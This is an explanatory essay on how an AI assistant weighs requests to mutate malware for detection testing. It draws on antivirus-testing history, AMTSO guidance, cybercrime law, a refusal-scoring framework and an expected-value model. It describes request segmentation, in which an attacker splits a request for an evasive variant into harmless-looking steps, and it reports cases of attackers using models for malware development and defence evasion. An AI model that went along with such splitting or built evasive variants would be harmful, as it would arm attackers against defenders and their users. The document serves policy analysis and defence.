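# How an AI assistant should handle requests to mutate known malware for detection testing

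## What does a request to mutate malware for a detection test ask for?

Malware is software written to steal or destroy data, spy on people or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. Organisations use security products to catch it, and many employ people to test those products. In one kind of test, the tester changes a malicious program that the products already catch, then checks whether they catch the changed version. A changed program that does the same harm as the original is called a malware variant, and producing one is called mutation.

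Some testers ask an AI assistant to do this work. A variant that gets past a company's defences in a test would also get past them in an attack, so security people call such work dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. The request is also vague. "Mutate this so we can test our detection" can mean anything from explaining a weakness in a rule to making a program that one particular product cannot catch. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how detection works and fails.

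### How security products recognise malware

The oldest detection method is to check a file's content. A vendor finds a distinctive pattern in a malicious program and adds it to a list that the product compares with every new file. The narrowest pattern is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, which in practice matches only that exact file.

A second method is to monitor what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which machines it contacts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software works largely this way. It monitors an organisation's computers for malicious activity and reports what it finds to a security team. Both methods can use detection rules, which are written conditions about a file's content or a program's behaviour that make a product raise an alert when they are met.

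The third method uses a statistical model instead of a written condition. The vendor trains the model on large collections of malicious and harmless examples, and the model scores each new file or event by how closely it resembles the malicious ones. Many products combine all three methods.

Each detection method can miss a new variant. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), published by the US standards institute NIST, noted that antivirus products mainly look for characteristics of known malware. They do this well but do much worse against customised malware, and by then toolkits had made customisation trivial for unskilled attackers. The reasoning still holds for any rule that depends on a detail the attacker can choose. Behavioural rules can have the same fault. According to SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient*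 (2024), if two tools do functionally the same thing and a rule catches only one of them, the rule describes the tool rather than the behaviour. A learned model may generalise better, but nobody can tell which variants it will miss by reading it, so a tester has to try examples.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes three properties of a detection rule in its *Definitions*. Precision is the share of the events the rule matches that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious events that it catches. Robustness is the effort an attacker needs to evade it. Suppose 100 malicious events occur in a month and a rule fires 50 times, 40 of them on malicious events. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Neither figure measures how long the rule will keep working once attackers adapt, which is why the centre scores robustness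 separately.

More robust detection rules often raise more false alarms. Matching a file's hash raises almost none but is barely robust. A rule that depends on a step no attacker can skip is robust, but legitimate software may take the same step hundreds of times a day. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) advises defenders to look first for signals that appear however an attacker carries out a technique, then choose those most specific to malicious activity, and only then add exceptions to cut false alarms.

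Many teams chart their detection coverage using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and colour a technique green once they have a rule for it. This can hide how much the rules miss. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes counting how many of the distinct ways of carrying out a technique the rules detect. If there are eight and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, but the chart shows the same green square as it would for all eight. A team whose rule caught last month's sample may have coverage this low and not know it until somebody tries one of the other six ways.

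### Where the wish for a variant arises

Detection engineering is the work of writing, testing and maintaining detection rules, and it runs in a cycle. The team picks a threat it is likely to face, works out what traces the attack would leave in its records, writes a rule for those traces, tests it and revises it to catch what it missed. To test a rule, engineers replay recorded attack data or simulate the behaviour that should trigger the rule, according to NVISO's *Detection Engineering* (2025). Wunder (2019), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, describes a smaller cycle within this one, in which engineers write a search that finds the malicious behaviour, revise it to remove false alarms, check that it still finds the behaviour, and repeat.

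That last check matters because any repair can break something. But it is limited, because catching the sample a rule was written for is the easiest test of that rule. In a 2022 article for the training organisation SANS, Jorge Orchilles therefore lists attempts to bypass an alert and variations in the attacker's procedure among the feedback that leads a team to repeat the cycle.

Teams with enough staff do this as a purple-team exercise, in which a red team plays the attacker, a blue team defends, and the two work together to improve detection. In Wunder's version, the blue team hands over a rule, the red team carries out an attack that the rule misses, the blue team rewrites the rule to depend on something harder to change, and the red team tries again. A mature team can automate this exchange to notice when an edit has weakened a rule or new variants have begun to get through. Much of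 the red team's work is adversary emulation, the authorised imitation of a known attacker's behaviour. MITRE (2017) recommended it for building, testing and refining behavioural detection.

Some financial firms must run such exercises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs simulated attacks on the live systems of designated financial firms and provides for purple teaming in the closing phase, including discussing alternative attack scenarios and trying them on live systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) sets the deadline for purple teaming at ten weeks after the active attack phase ends. DNB (2026), the Dutch central bank, requires purple teaming in every test under its own framework.

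A defender who asks for something slightly different from the last sample is asking for a normal part of the job, but security testers have long disagreed about whether that should ever be newly made malware. For a formal exercise, the ECB expects the participants to agree on scope, objectives, timing and rules of engagement, and it makes a control team responsible for managing the risks. An assistant that receives two lines of text and an attached file can't see any of these arrangements, even when they all exist.

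### Four requests under one description

Four different jobs can hide behind the same description. In ascending order of risk, the requester may want the assistant to:

1. explain why a detection rule is brittle;
2. produce harmless test data that should trigger the rule;
3. alter a working malware sample to see whether the rule still fires;
4. keep altering a sample until a named product misses it.

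The answer to request 1 is an explanation. It might be that the rule matches a value the attacker can choose freely, along with a suggestion for something sturdier to match. For the rule's maintainer, this amounts to code review. Many rules are public, and an attacker with a copy of the rule could learn from the same explanation, but would still have to do all the work of building a variant. Most of the information in the explanation can be read from the rule anyway.

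Fulfilling Request 2 gives the requester invented log records, or an inert file, with the features the rule looks for. None of it can carry out an attack, and it is of little use to somebody trying to avoid detection because it is made to trigger an alert. In another chapter of the guide to which Wunder contributed, Blake Strom, Tim Schulz and Katie Nickels describe a test in which a sound rule raises no alert because the computer's logs were not reaching the central system. Harmless data can reveal that kind of failure to defenders, but it can't show how well the rule detects an attack that looks different, because the data was made to match the rule.

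Request 3 gives the requester a new piece of working malware. This is the largest step in the series, since nothing the first two requests produce can damage a computer. When the assistant writes the variant, no one yet knows whether the detection rule will catch it. If it does, the defender has some evidence that the rule is robust. Otherwise, the defender has found a gap and now has a program that can get past the rule. In either case, the variant would do the same harm as the original if it left the laboratory, and a variant that one company's rule catches may still get past another company's.

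Request 4 changes the stopping point to when the product fails, so the requester is left with working malware and evidence that a particular product fails to detect it. If the weakness lies in the vendor's own detection, other customers may well share it until the vendor fixes it. A defender does learn that the product can be beaten, but would have learned most of that from one failed detection, and the additional rounds select only for evasion.

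That last request, for a variant that a working product fails to notice, falls under what MITRE calls Stealth. ATT&CK long had a single category, defence evasion, for anything an attacker does to stop security products from noticing an attack. MITRE split that category into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). MITRE's *Stealth* covers concealment that leaves the defensive systems intact, and Defense Impairment covers direct interference with them. A request for a program that disables the product goes beyond all four requests, whatever test the requester has in mind.

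Requests 3 and 4 are hard to separate in practice. Someone can ask for a single alteration, run the test privately, report that the product still caught the sample, and ask for one more. Each message fits request 3, but together they amount to request 4. This is a case of request segmentation, the splitting of a harmful task into small requests that each look harmless, although here even the small requests are not all that harmless. An assistant that judges each message on its own will miss the pattern.

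### Why the wording does not settle who is asking

A defender could truthfully write "change this sample so I can check whether our EDR still catches it". An attacker also wants to know whether the EDR will catch the sample, so if an attacker sent the same request, only the word "our" would be false, and the assistant cannot check that word by reading the request.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found this overlap between defenders' and attackers' requests in 2,390 real prompts from a collegiate competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, but a student asking how a piece of malware persists on a machine uses the same words an attacker would. Newer models may well respond differently from the 2024 models in the study, but the overlap will remain because it comes from the subject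 matter.

Adding a reason helps less than one would hope. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers often pose as security researchers, so both groups claim to be authorised. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, makes the same point about stated purposes in general: a user can easily attach a defensive one to a harmful request. The wording usually shows which of the four requests is being made, and therefore what the requester will have at the end, but it is a poor guide to who the requester is.

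### What the assistant can do

Yes and no are only the two ends of the range. An assistant that receives one of these requests has six options, some of which it can combine:

- **Full help.** The assistant does the task as the requester put it.
- **Partial help.** It does the part that carries little risk and says plainly what it has left out. It might explain a rule's weakness and rewrite the rule, for instance, without touching the sample.
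- **A question about context.** It asks which rule is under test, where the test will run or what decision depends on the result. The reply proves nothing about identity, but it may reveal that request 2 would do.
- **An alternative.** It proposes another way to answer the tester's question that needs no new malware.
- **Referral to verified access.** It points to a scheme under which a provider checks people's identity and work and then relaxes its safeguards for them.
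- **Refusal.** It declines, ideally with a reason.

The company that runs the assistant has more options because it can see more than one conversation. Irregular's list for providers ranges from allowing a request, to allowing it with monitoring or after verification, to refusing with monitoring, to refusing outright. These measures mostly determine who gets an answer and whether anyone monitors the user afterwards. Partial help and alternatives change the answer itself, so an assistant can offer them to a user nobody has verified.

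## Do security testers accept newly made malware variants?

Antivirus companies long treated making new malware as taboo, even for tests in a closed laboratory. Testers who imitate targeted attacks have since begun designing their own attacks, under certain conditions. Much of the reasoning on both sides goes back to August 2006, when an American consumer magazine revealed that it had commissioned thousands of new variants to compare antivirus products.

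### The Consumer Reports test

*Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the non-profit Consumers Union, is better known for reviewing cars and appliances. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reports that the magazine had 5,500 variants made from six categories of known viruses to compare 12 antivirus products for its September 2006 issue. Dunn's *Virus-creating magazine slammed* (2006) reports that the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators helped design the test and keep it realistic.

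The magazine wanted to measure how well antivirus products predict new threats. The products relied heavily on signatures (patterns from known malware), which a vendor can only write after somebody has found the program. For anything newer, they fell back on heuristics, general signs that a file is malicious. In *AV Vendors Flip Over CU’s ‘Dummy Viruses’*, Evon Beckford of Consumers Union explained that prediction is needed because signatures don't update instantly. Beckford added that virus writers, especially inexperienced ones, usually modify an existing virus. On that reasoning, a variant of a known virus fairly represents future threats. According to Crystal Coast Tech, Beckford knew of no other way to run such a test and thought the benefits far outweighed the risks.

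Antivirus companies objected almost unanimously. John Hawes of the trade journal Virus Bulletin saw no need to add to the glut of new viruses. Graham Cluley of Sophos pointed out that 185,000 already existed, and David Emm of Kaspersky Lab said the company was adding about 200 signatures a day. Cluley's argument is weak, because testing a product on viruses it already knows doesn't show whether it can detect new ones. Emm's is better, because at that rate a patient tester could collect new malware without making any.

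Igor Muttik of McAfee, quoted by Eckelberry in *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, warned that viruses made for a test can leak and cause real trouble. The columnist Larry Seltzer thought this overblown. He replied in *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006) that careless people can cause harm with almost anything on a network, that there was no notorious history of test malware escaping, and that researchers who publish software vulnerabilities had done far more damage to bystanders while keeping their good reputations. His reply is reasonable for a laboratory that takes precautions, but it gives no reassurance about a tester whose precautions are unknown.

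Muttik also doubted that the test was realistic. The magazine had described its variants as the kind a reader would most likely encounter in real life, but the testers had no way of knowing that. ESET's *how do you test anti virus for unknown virus detection* (2006) made the same criticism.

The more fundamental objection was scientific. Joe Wells, a veteran virus researcher, had argued in an open letter in 2000 that testing with simulated viruses inverts the results, because a product that correctly ignores a harmless imitation loses marks. Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* revived the letter for the 2006 dispute. Altered real malware raises a similar problem, since the alteration may have broken it. In *AV Testing SANS virus creation* (2006), the independent researcher David Harley complained that the magazine had published only a bare outline of its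 method. As far as outsiders knew, the collection could have been 5,500 garbage files, in which case the highest-scoring products would be those raising the most false alarms.

Wells thought that a tester would become a distributor of viruses if it sent its samples to another laboratory for checking, but that nobody could verify the test if it refused. This dilemma is less severe than Wells suggested, because testers and vendors already exchange real malware under controls, and Harley himself suggested independent verification.

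The critics wanted retrospective tests, in which the tester stops updating a product, waits a month or more, and then runs it against malware that has appeared in the meantime. This tests the product on real malware that it has no signatures for, and nobody has to create new samples. Seltzer had run such a test for *PC Magazine* and found a drawback, which is that a longer wait yields more samples but the result then describes an older version of the product. Even so, the method had already shown that products were much weaker against unknown viruses. The laboratory AV-Comparatives found that most products caught about 98% of known viruses, while the best caught 58% of unknown ones.

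Those figures support the magazine's suspicion, if not its method. Peter Firstbrook of the research firm Gartner said vendors all claimed some predictive ability and then protested when somebody tested it. Alan Paller, research director at SANS, wrote in its newsletter, SANS (2006), that the companies should thank the magazine for doing their product research. The vendors had an interest in discrediting the test. Harley had less of one, and conceded that scanners were much worse at detecting unknown viruses than known ones. He also did not rule out writing new variants, and left individual researchers to decide whether it was necessary. He objected that this test did not need new variants and that the magazine had not shown that the ones it used worked.

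### The opposite mistake with Spycar

Two weeks later the same magazine was criticized for reviewing anti-spyware products without using any spyware. The testers had run Spycar, a set of 17 small programs that make harmless changes of the kind spyware makes, such as replacing the browser's start page. According to a letter from the magazine that appeared in Sunbelt Blog's *The Consumer Reports testing scandal*, they first recorded which changes each product blocked, then let the programs run again, scanned the computer, and counted how many changes were left.

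Spycar's developers had built it for the first of those jobs, testing whether a product reacts to suspicious behaviour from a program it has never seen. It cannot show whether the product finds and removes actual spyware, because a good scanner has no reason to remove a harmless setting. The developers had written on their website and in the licence that Spycar should not be the only test, as Virus Bulletin's *Testing patience* (2006) pointed out. One of them, Ed Skoudis, said in Patrizio's *Vendors Cry Foul Over Anti-Spyware Tests* (2006) that they were disappointed the magazine had not used a broader approach. The magazine answered that Spycar best captured the software's flexibility.

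Alex Eckelberry, who led the criticism, was president of a company that sold a competing product, but the developers' own instructions support what he said. In eWeek's *The Malware Testing Standards Problem*, Seltzer found both of the magazine's tests interesting but thought each also needed real malware. A harmless imitation can answer a narrow question well, as long as the tester doesn't claim that the result shows anything more.

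### Nine reasons for making samples

Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, partly to settle such quarrels. *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), which AMTSO's members first adopted in October 2009, presents arguments for and against creating malware for testing. AMTSO stated that it was not endorsing the arguments in favour.

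The debaters disagreed even about what counts as creating malware. Some said any change to a malicious file produces a new variant. Others said malware is defined by what it does, so a change that adds no new function does not create new malware. Both sides agreed that writing a new program is creation, even if it uses only known methods. They also agreed that a tester who devises a new method should never publish the sample, because malware authors could learn from it.

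The paper then examines nine reasons a tester might give.

| Reason for making a sample | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| To test detection of malware that has no signature | Only a sample the tester made is certain to be unknown | Fresh real malware is plentiful, and artificial samples may not resemble it |
| To see whether a product copes with one particular disguise | The tester can start from a sample the product is known to catch | Collected samples would answer the same question |
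| To mimic what attackers do | Attackers will soon make the same change | The tester can wait for them, and if they never do it, it mimics nobody |
| To test against the output of a criminal toolkit | Much malware comes from such kits, and the tester knows the sample's origin | Buying a kit funds criminals |
| To enlarge a test set | Some customers want large numbers | Copies that behave alike add no information |
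| To have extra-fresh samples | No vendor has seen them | They are artificial, and real fresh ones are easy to find |
| To be independent of vendors | Vendors supply many of the samples testers use | Independent researchers can supply samples instead |
| To save time and money | New testers lack access to shared collections | Convenience matters less than accuracy |
| To test a specific product claim | A claim to stop every program of some type needs methods no attacker has used yet | The result covers only that claim, and the method may never appear in an attack |

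Some of these reasons are poor by any standard. Turning 1,000 samples into 10,000 makes a report look thorough without telling the reader anything new. The strongest reasons are to test detection of malware that has no signature and to check a specific claim about a product, because existing samples may not be able to show either. The debaters also noted that retrospective tests were becoming less reliable. Products had begun to consult the vendor's servers while running, so a tester could no longer freeze a product at a chosen date and be sure how it would have performed.

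AMTSO is firm that samples must not leave the laboratory, whoever made them, and it does not condone releasing malware to the public under any circumstances. Keeping samples contained is harder than it sounds because many security products need an internet connection to function. The argument for making unknown samples includes a further safeguard, which is that the tester should restrict the malicious function so that it cannot work outside the laboratory.

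The paper's usual advice, to collect real samples, assumes that some exist. Medeiros Nunes de Castro and Aycock (2013), in *Sample creation not considered harmful*, argued that testing standards are inherently biased towards existing malware and common platforms. They considered the bias understandable, but thought it left testers with little guidance on new kinds of platform and new protective technology. Starting from AMTSO's documents, they looked for ways to extend testing to these cases safely. Their point is hard to rebut for a device that nobody has attacked yet, because there are no samples to collect and a retrospective test would have to wait for the first victims.

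This exception is narrower than many requesters would like. When another critic objected to the AMTSO paper in 2010, Harley replied that testers who make malware because they cannot get samples probably lack the knowledge to make realistic ones. A company testing a rule for ordinary office computers is more often in the position of those testers than in that of de Castro and Aycock.

### How carefully researchers handle malware

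The safeguards that academic malware researchers report give some idea of how well professional status indicates care. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, examined 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose experiments involved running malware. It classed 28 of these as needing containment, meaning measures that stop the malware from harming outside computers while it runs. Of the 28, 20 did not mention containment, six described the measures used, and two stated that they had deliberately used none. Leading conferences did little better, with seven of 11 papers not mentioning containment.

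A paper's failure to mention precautions is weak evidence of carelessness, because researchers short of pages may leave them out. The reviewers did, however, look for precautions in related papers and technical reports, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Most of these studies also used existing malware. The review does establish that readers and referees usually had no way to check whether precautions were taken.

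Rossow and colleagues also found problems with collected samples, supposedly the safer choice. They estimated that between 3% and 33% of 44,958 files submitted to a public malware-analysis service were legitimate software. Harley's worry about garbage files therefore applies to collections too, and a tester has to validate samples whether they were found or made. However, eight of the 36 papers they reviewed relied on malware that the papers' own authors controlled, and Rossow and colleagues doubted that it behaved as it would on a victim's computer.

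Many malicious programs show what they do only when connected to the internet, so testers in a sealed laboratory may also observe nothing of interest. Rossow and colleagues recommended allowing some internet access while redirecting infection attempts and blocking attacks on others, then reporting how these limits affected the results.

### From product reviews to imitation attacks

Collected samples suit tests of defences against mass malware, which strikes many victims in much the same form, but an intruder who has picked one company will prepare for that company. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing Protection Against Targeted Attacks* (2016) therefore compared tests of such protection with penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a client's systems. AMTSO recommended attacks that target the specific network in the test and "possibly also the specific solutions being tested".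 It was now accepting attacks that testers built with a particular product in mind, seven years after the debate over whether to alter a file at all.

The reason for the change is that targeted attackers prepare for the product their victim uses. If a company running product X is breached, nobody can conclude that product Y would have prevented it, even if Y detects everything the intruder did, because the intruder would have prepared differently for Y. A buyer therefore learns little from a test that runs the same attacks against both products and counts the blocks. AMTSO suggested grading attacks by the skill, time and resources they demand, and rating a product by how much of these an attacker needs to defeat it. This is close to robustness as described in the previous section.

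AMTSO wanted testers using this new freedom to choose and categorise their attack methods beforehand, partly so that the result would not simply measure the attacker's skill. It also wanted them to include normal office activity to catch false alarms, and to take all possible steps to protect other people's systems when running real malware on a connected network. To test attacks through unreported software flaws, AMTSO suggested building a known flaw into the test software, because finding a real one and keeping it secret could endanger people who use the affected software.

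In 2016 the security company Cylance marketed its product with public demonstrations that compared it with rivals' products on 100 recent malware samples and 100 "mutated" ones. In an article that Low (2017) reposted, Cylance executives defended the practice by saying "We do exactly what the enemy does". A competitor complained that important protections in the rival products had been switched off for the demonstrations. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, listed malware creation among several discredited practices that were returning, and repeated that a tester cannot be sure an altered sample is still malware. He conceded that the industry might have seen less malware creation if it had talked less about safety and its own ethics and more about the technical doubts.

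By 2025 and 2026, attacking one's own defences had become routine. Companies buy products that run imitation attacks on a schedule, and purple teams do the same by hand, in some financial firms because regulators require it. *apt strategic attacks require strategic tests*, from the test laboratory AV-TEST, describes how to assess EDR against targeted attacks. Academic researchers also use software to generate altered malware in bulk and measure how well machine-learning detectors catch it. AMTSO's *Documents* lists the papers of 2009 and 2016 as archived, and the newest guidance covers security products for AI agents, scams and phishing, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running suspicious files. These practices don't make new working malware a routine part of a rule check, because much adversary emulation reproduces an attacker's behaviour without it.

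### What the law requires

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, requires states that join to make it a crime to produce or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access or data interference, if the person intends it to be used for one. Paragraph 2 excludes production or possession for other purposes, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The convention binds states, so a tester has to check national law.

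In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to use it to commit a computer crime or help with one. The section has no exception for testing, but a tester who makes a variant for an authorised test commits no offence under it because they lack that intention. Supplying a program is also an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if they don't intend that.

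German law also lacks a written exception. Section 202c of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by producing, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Sections 303a and 303b extend this to altering data and sabotaging computers. Security professionals feared that the wording covered their ordinary tools and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because the complainants faced no real risk of prosecution. It reasoned that section 202c does not cover a tool that merely could be used in an attack, and that someone who obtains actual malware for authorised testing does not intend to prepare a crime. A tester who alters a working virus would probably have to rely on this lack of intent, because the virus was written for a criminal purpose.

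All three texts make the person's purpose decisive, and a written agreement with the systems' owner is the obvious evidence of it. The agreement covers only those systems, so a tester whose variant escapes into someone else's network has no permission there, and other laws may apply.

### When professionals accept a new variant

The law sets a lower bar than the profession does. A tester can act with a lawful purpose and still run a worthless or reckless test. The critics and defenders of 2006 disagreed about whether the magazine should have made its variants, yet their arguments and AMTSO's guidance point to much the same conditions:

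- **Need.** The test asks something that collected malware or a harmless imitation cannot answer.
- **Authority.** The owner of the systems has agreed to the test, and somebody is responsible for its risks.
- **Containment.** The variant stays in the laboratory or within the agreed systems, and the tester does not publish it.
- **Validity.** Somebody has checked that the variant still does the harm that the product should detect.
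- **Honest reporting.** The tester publishes enough of the method for others to judge it, and claims no more than the test measured.

Consumer Reports probably met the conditions on authority and containment, but its critics had good grounds to dispute the need for new variants, and outsiders could not check validity. Cylance had the added problem that it chose the samples while selling one of the products being tested.

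Harley and other critics pressed hardest on whether new variants are needed. Need is also the condition that an AI assistant can best judge from a conversation, since it has to take authority and containment on trust.

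## How much would a new variant help an attacker, and how much a defender?

Even when a tester needs a new variant, an assistant has to compare how much that variant would help an attacker with how much it would help a defender.

### Five dimensions of a request

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose making this comparison by rating a request on five dimensions, using only its technical content. Most of them work at Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

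| Dimension | What it measures | Categories, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's total work the model would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the requester were an attacker | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise a correct answer would show | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
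| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the requester's defences | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such a request | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Contribution and complexity together give an estimate of how much the answer raises an attack's chance of success. Combining that estimate with the harm the attack would do gives the answer's value to an attacker. Its value to defenders depends on how much it helps them and how often they ask for it. Complexity matters to defenders too, because doing a difficult task well helps those who lack the expertise to do it themselves. Help with an easy task adds little for either side, since a web search would often be enough.

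Linder and colleagues judge harm one answer at a time but add up benefit over all users. They reason that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage, while defensive value accumulates in small amounts across many people. If one answer could serve several attacks, they suggest estimating the harm for each and taking either the average or the worst.

To build the framework, security experts wrote prompts that they considered harmless, dual-use or malicious, and labelled them on a set of candidate dimensions. They then looked for pairs of prompts with identical labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and revised the dimensions to separate them. They stopped when they could find no more obvious pairs. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the result is organised expert opinion. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example on whether one data-extraction task required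 an apprentice's or a practitioner's skill. Their frequency ratings were the most subjective, because each expert had worked in different organisations. These ratings should probably come from usage data instead.

MITRE's ATT&CK can't replace such a framework, because it classifies what an attacker does without estimating the harm or the legitimate uses. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests to make a script start automatically, one on Windows and one on a network device. ATT&CK puts both in the same category, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common in legitimate work, since administrators routinely do this on Windows.

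### Why the experts ignored stated intent

The experts disregarded any purpose stated in a prompt, because a malicious user can easily hide the real one. In the main example, a user supplies login details for a company's cloud storage and asks the model to find files that seem to contain passwords, download them and delete the access logs. Three frontier models refused one version of this request and complied with another that differed only in its preamble. The refused version was apparently the one in which the user stated a malicious purpose.

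The experts judged that fulfilling the request would contribute meaningfully to an attack, with medium risk and limited benefit to defenders, and that such requests are rarely made for legitimate purposes. Those ratings make it hard to justify complying with either version of the request. A policy that depends on the preamble stops only attackers who state their intent. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the research, therefore recommends comparing a request's offensive and defensive value instead of asking whether it is offensive.

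Ignoring intent altogether goes a little too far, though. An admission of malicious purpose is strong evidence, because hardly any defenders pose as attackers. An assistant can count it against a request without counting a claim to be a defender in the request's favour, since attackers often make that claim and it is therefore weak evidence.

### Scoring the four requests

The table below scores the four graded requests using categories from Linder and colleagues. They did not score requests to mutate malware themselves, and the scores here are a judgement that a security expert could reasonably dispute.

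| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain why a detection rule is brittle | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite common |
| 2. Produce harmless test data | None or almost none | Negligible | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common |
| 3. Alter a working sample to see whether the rule still fires | Meaningful | Medium or high | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite uncommon |
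| 4. Keep altering a sample until a named product misses it | Meaningful to near-full | High | Expert | Moderate | Quite uncommon |

Request 3 counts as a meaningful contribution because the assistant does the main technical work, although an attacker would still have to get the program onto a victim's computer. The risk depends on the malware. A variant of a simple password stealer might rate medium, while a variant of a self-spreading program that destroys data would rate high.

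In request 4, how much the assistant contributes depends on how far the attacker has got. If the attacker already has a way into a company that uses the named product, detection may be the last obstacle, and the assistant would then have done nearly all the remaining work. The complexity score follows the paper's closest example, a request for a simulated attack that evades a company's endpoint protection, which the experts placed in the top category.

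The defensive benefit is about the same for each request, because each concerns one rule or one gap. If anything, the explanation in request 1 helps the defender most, because it leads directly to a better rule. A variant that evades detection shows that a gap exists, but the defender still has to work out why. Linder and colleagues draw a similar distinction between finding a gap and actively improving a system.

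The risks start to outweigh the benefits between requests 2 and 3. From one to the other, the contribution rises from almost nothing to meaningful, the risk rises by at least two categories, and legitimate requests become less common, while the benefit stays roughly the same. Request 4 adds more risk, still with no clear gain for the defender.

The answer to request 3 also depends on how strict a developer wants to be. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without endorsing any. They describe the most restrictive as allowing only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would accept requests 1 and 2 and decline 3 and 4. They warn that it would also block many useful defensive requests. When the malware is of medium risk, their most permissive policy accepts request 3's exact combination of scores, and the other two decline it. So a developer can use the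 framework consistently and still decide to alter some samples, though this would be harder to justify for the most destructive malware.

### An expected-value test

None of the five dimensions measures what share of requesters are attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest adding one that does, since the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone.

Let p be the share of requesters who are malicious, H the extra harm expected from helping one of them, and B the benefit of helping one defender. On average, helping with a request does pH of harm and (1 − p)B of good. Declining is therefore better when

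pH > (1 − p)B.

Declining is better only if H exceeds 999B when p is 0.1%, 99B when p is 1%, or 9B when p is 10%. The possibility that a requester is an attacker is therefore a poor reason to decline unless an attacker would also gain far more from the answer than a defender would.

Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose an altered sample saves a defender $200 of work and raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points in an attack that would cost the victim $1 million, so H is $20,000. If 99 of 100 requesters are defenders, they gain $19,800 in total and the one attacker adds $20,000 of expected harm, so declining is very slightly better. Now suppose the requesters want only an explanation of a rule's weakness, which is also worth $200 to a defender but raises the attacker's chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. H is then $100, and the defenders' total gain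 is 198 times as large.

H measures uplift, which is what the answer adds to what the attacker could already do. If the attacker could get an equally good variant elsewhere within the hour, H is close to zero however destructive the malware is. B is likewise the difference in value to the defender between the requested answer and the next best alternative. Suppose harmless test data would give the defender three-quarters of the value of the altered sample. B then falls from $200 to $50, and at p = 1% declining is better once H exceeds $4,950. An uplift of only half a percentage point would be enough. The defender therefore loses much less when an assistant declines request 3 and offers a good alternative than when it only refuses.

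The share of attackers also varies with the request. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are 50 times as likely as other users to ask for a sample that a named product misses. Then about 5% of the people who ask for one are attackers, and H has to exceed only about 20B instead of 999B. A request that defenders seldom make therefore deserves more caution, although its rarity alone doesn't prove that the person making it is an attacker.

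The test is crude because it treats each request separately, although an attacker can use one variant against many victims and a vendor can use one failed test to protect many customers. It also relies on averages, so a developer who worries mainly about rare catastrophic attacks would decline at a lower H. Its main use is to show which estimates a disagreement depends on. For example, two people who disagree about request 3 may agree about the danger of malware and differ only over how many attackers ask or what else a defender could use.

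### What attackers have gained from models

Attackers want AI help with developing malware and evading defences. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 84.4% had used it for some form of defence evasion, a category that ATT&CK then defined broadly.

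That figure is the share of known attackers who seek such help, so it does not give p, the share of people seeking such help who are attackers. Estimating p would also require counting the defenders who seek it. Anthropic selected these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their activity, so they may not be typical even of the users it banned.

The analysis also suggests that help with evasion is often fairly routine. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Accounts with the highest scores sought help with evasion about as often as those with the lowest. The highest-scoring accounts were distinguished by hands-on work inside networks the attacker had already entered. Because the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed, this is only indirect evidence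 that the average uplift from evasion help is modest.

Individual cases from 2025 suggest the same thing. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to improve a piece of Windows malware step by step and then spread it through a fake version of a gaming tool. OpenAI judged that the actor was trying to work faster and that the malware's abilities were not particularly novel. It banned the accounts, its partners took down the download page, and it saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

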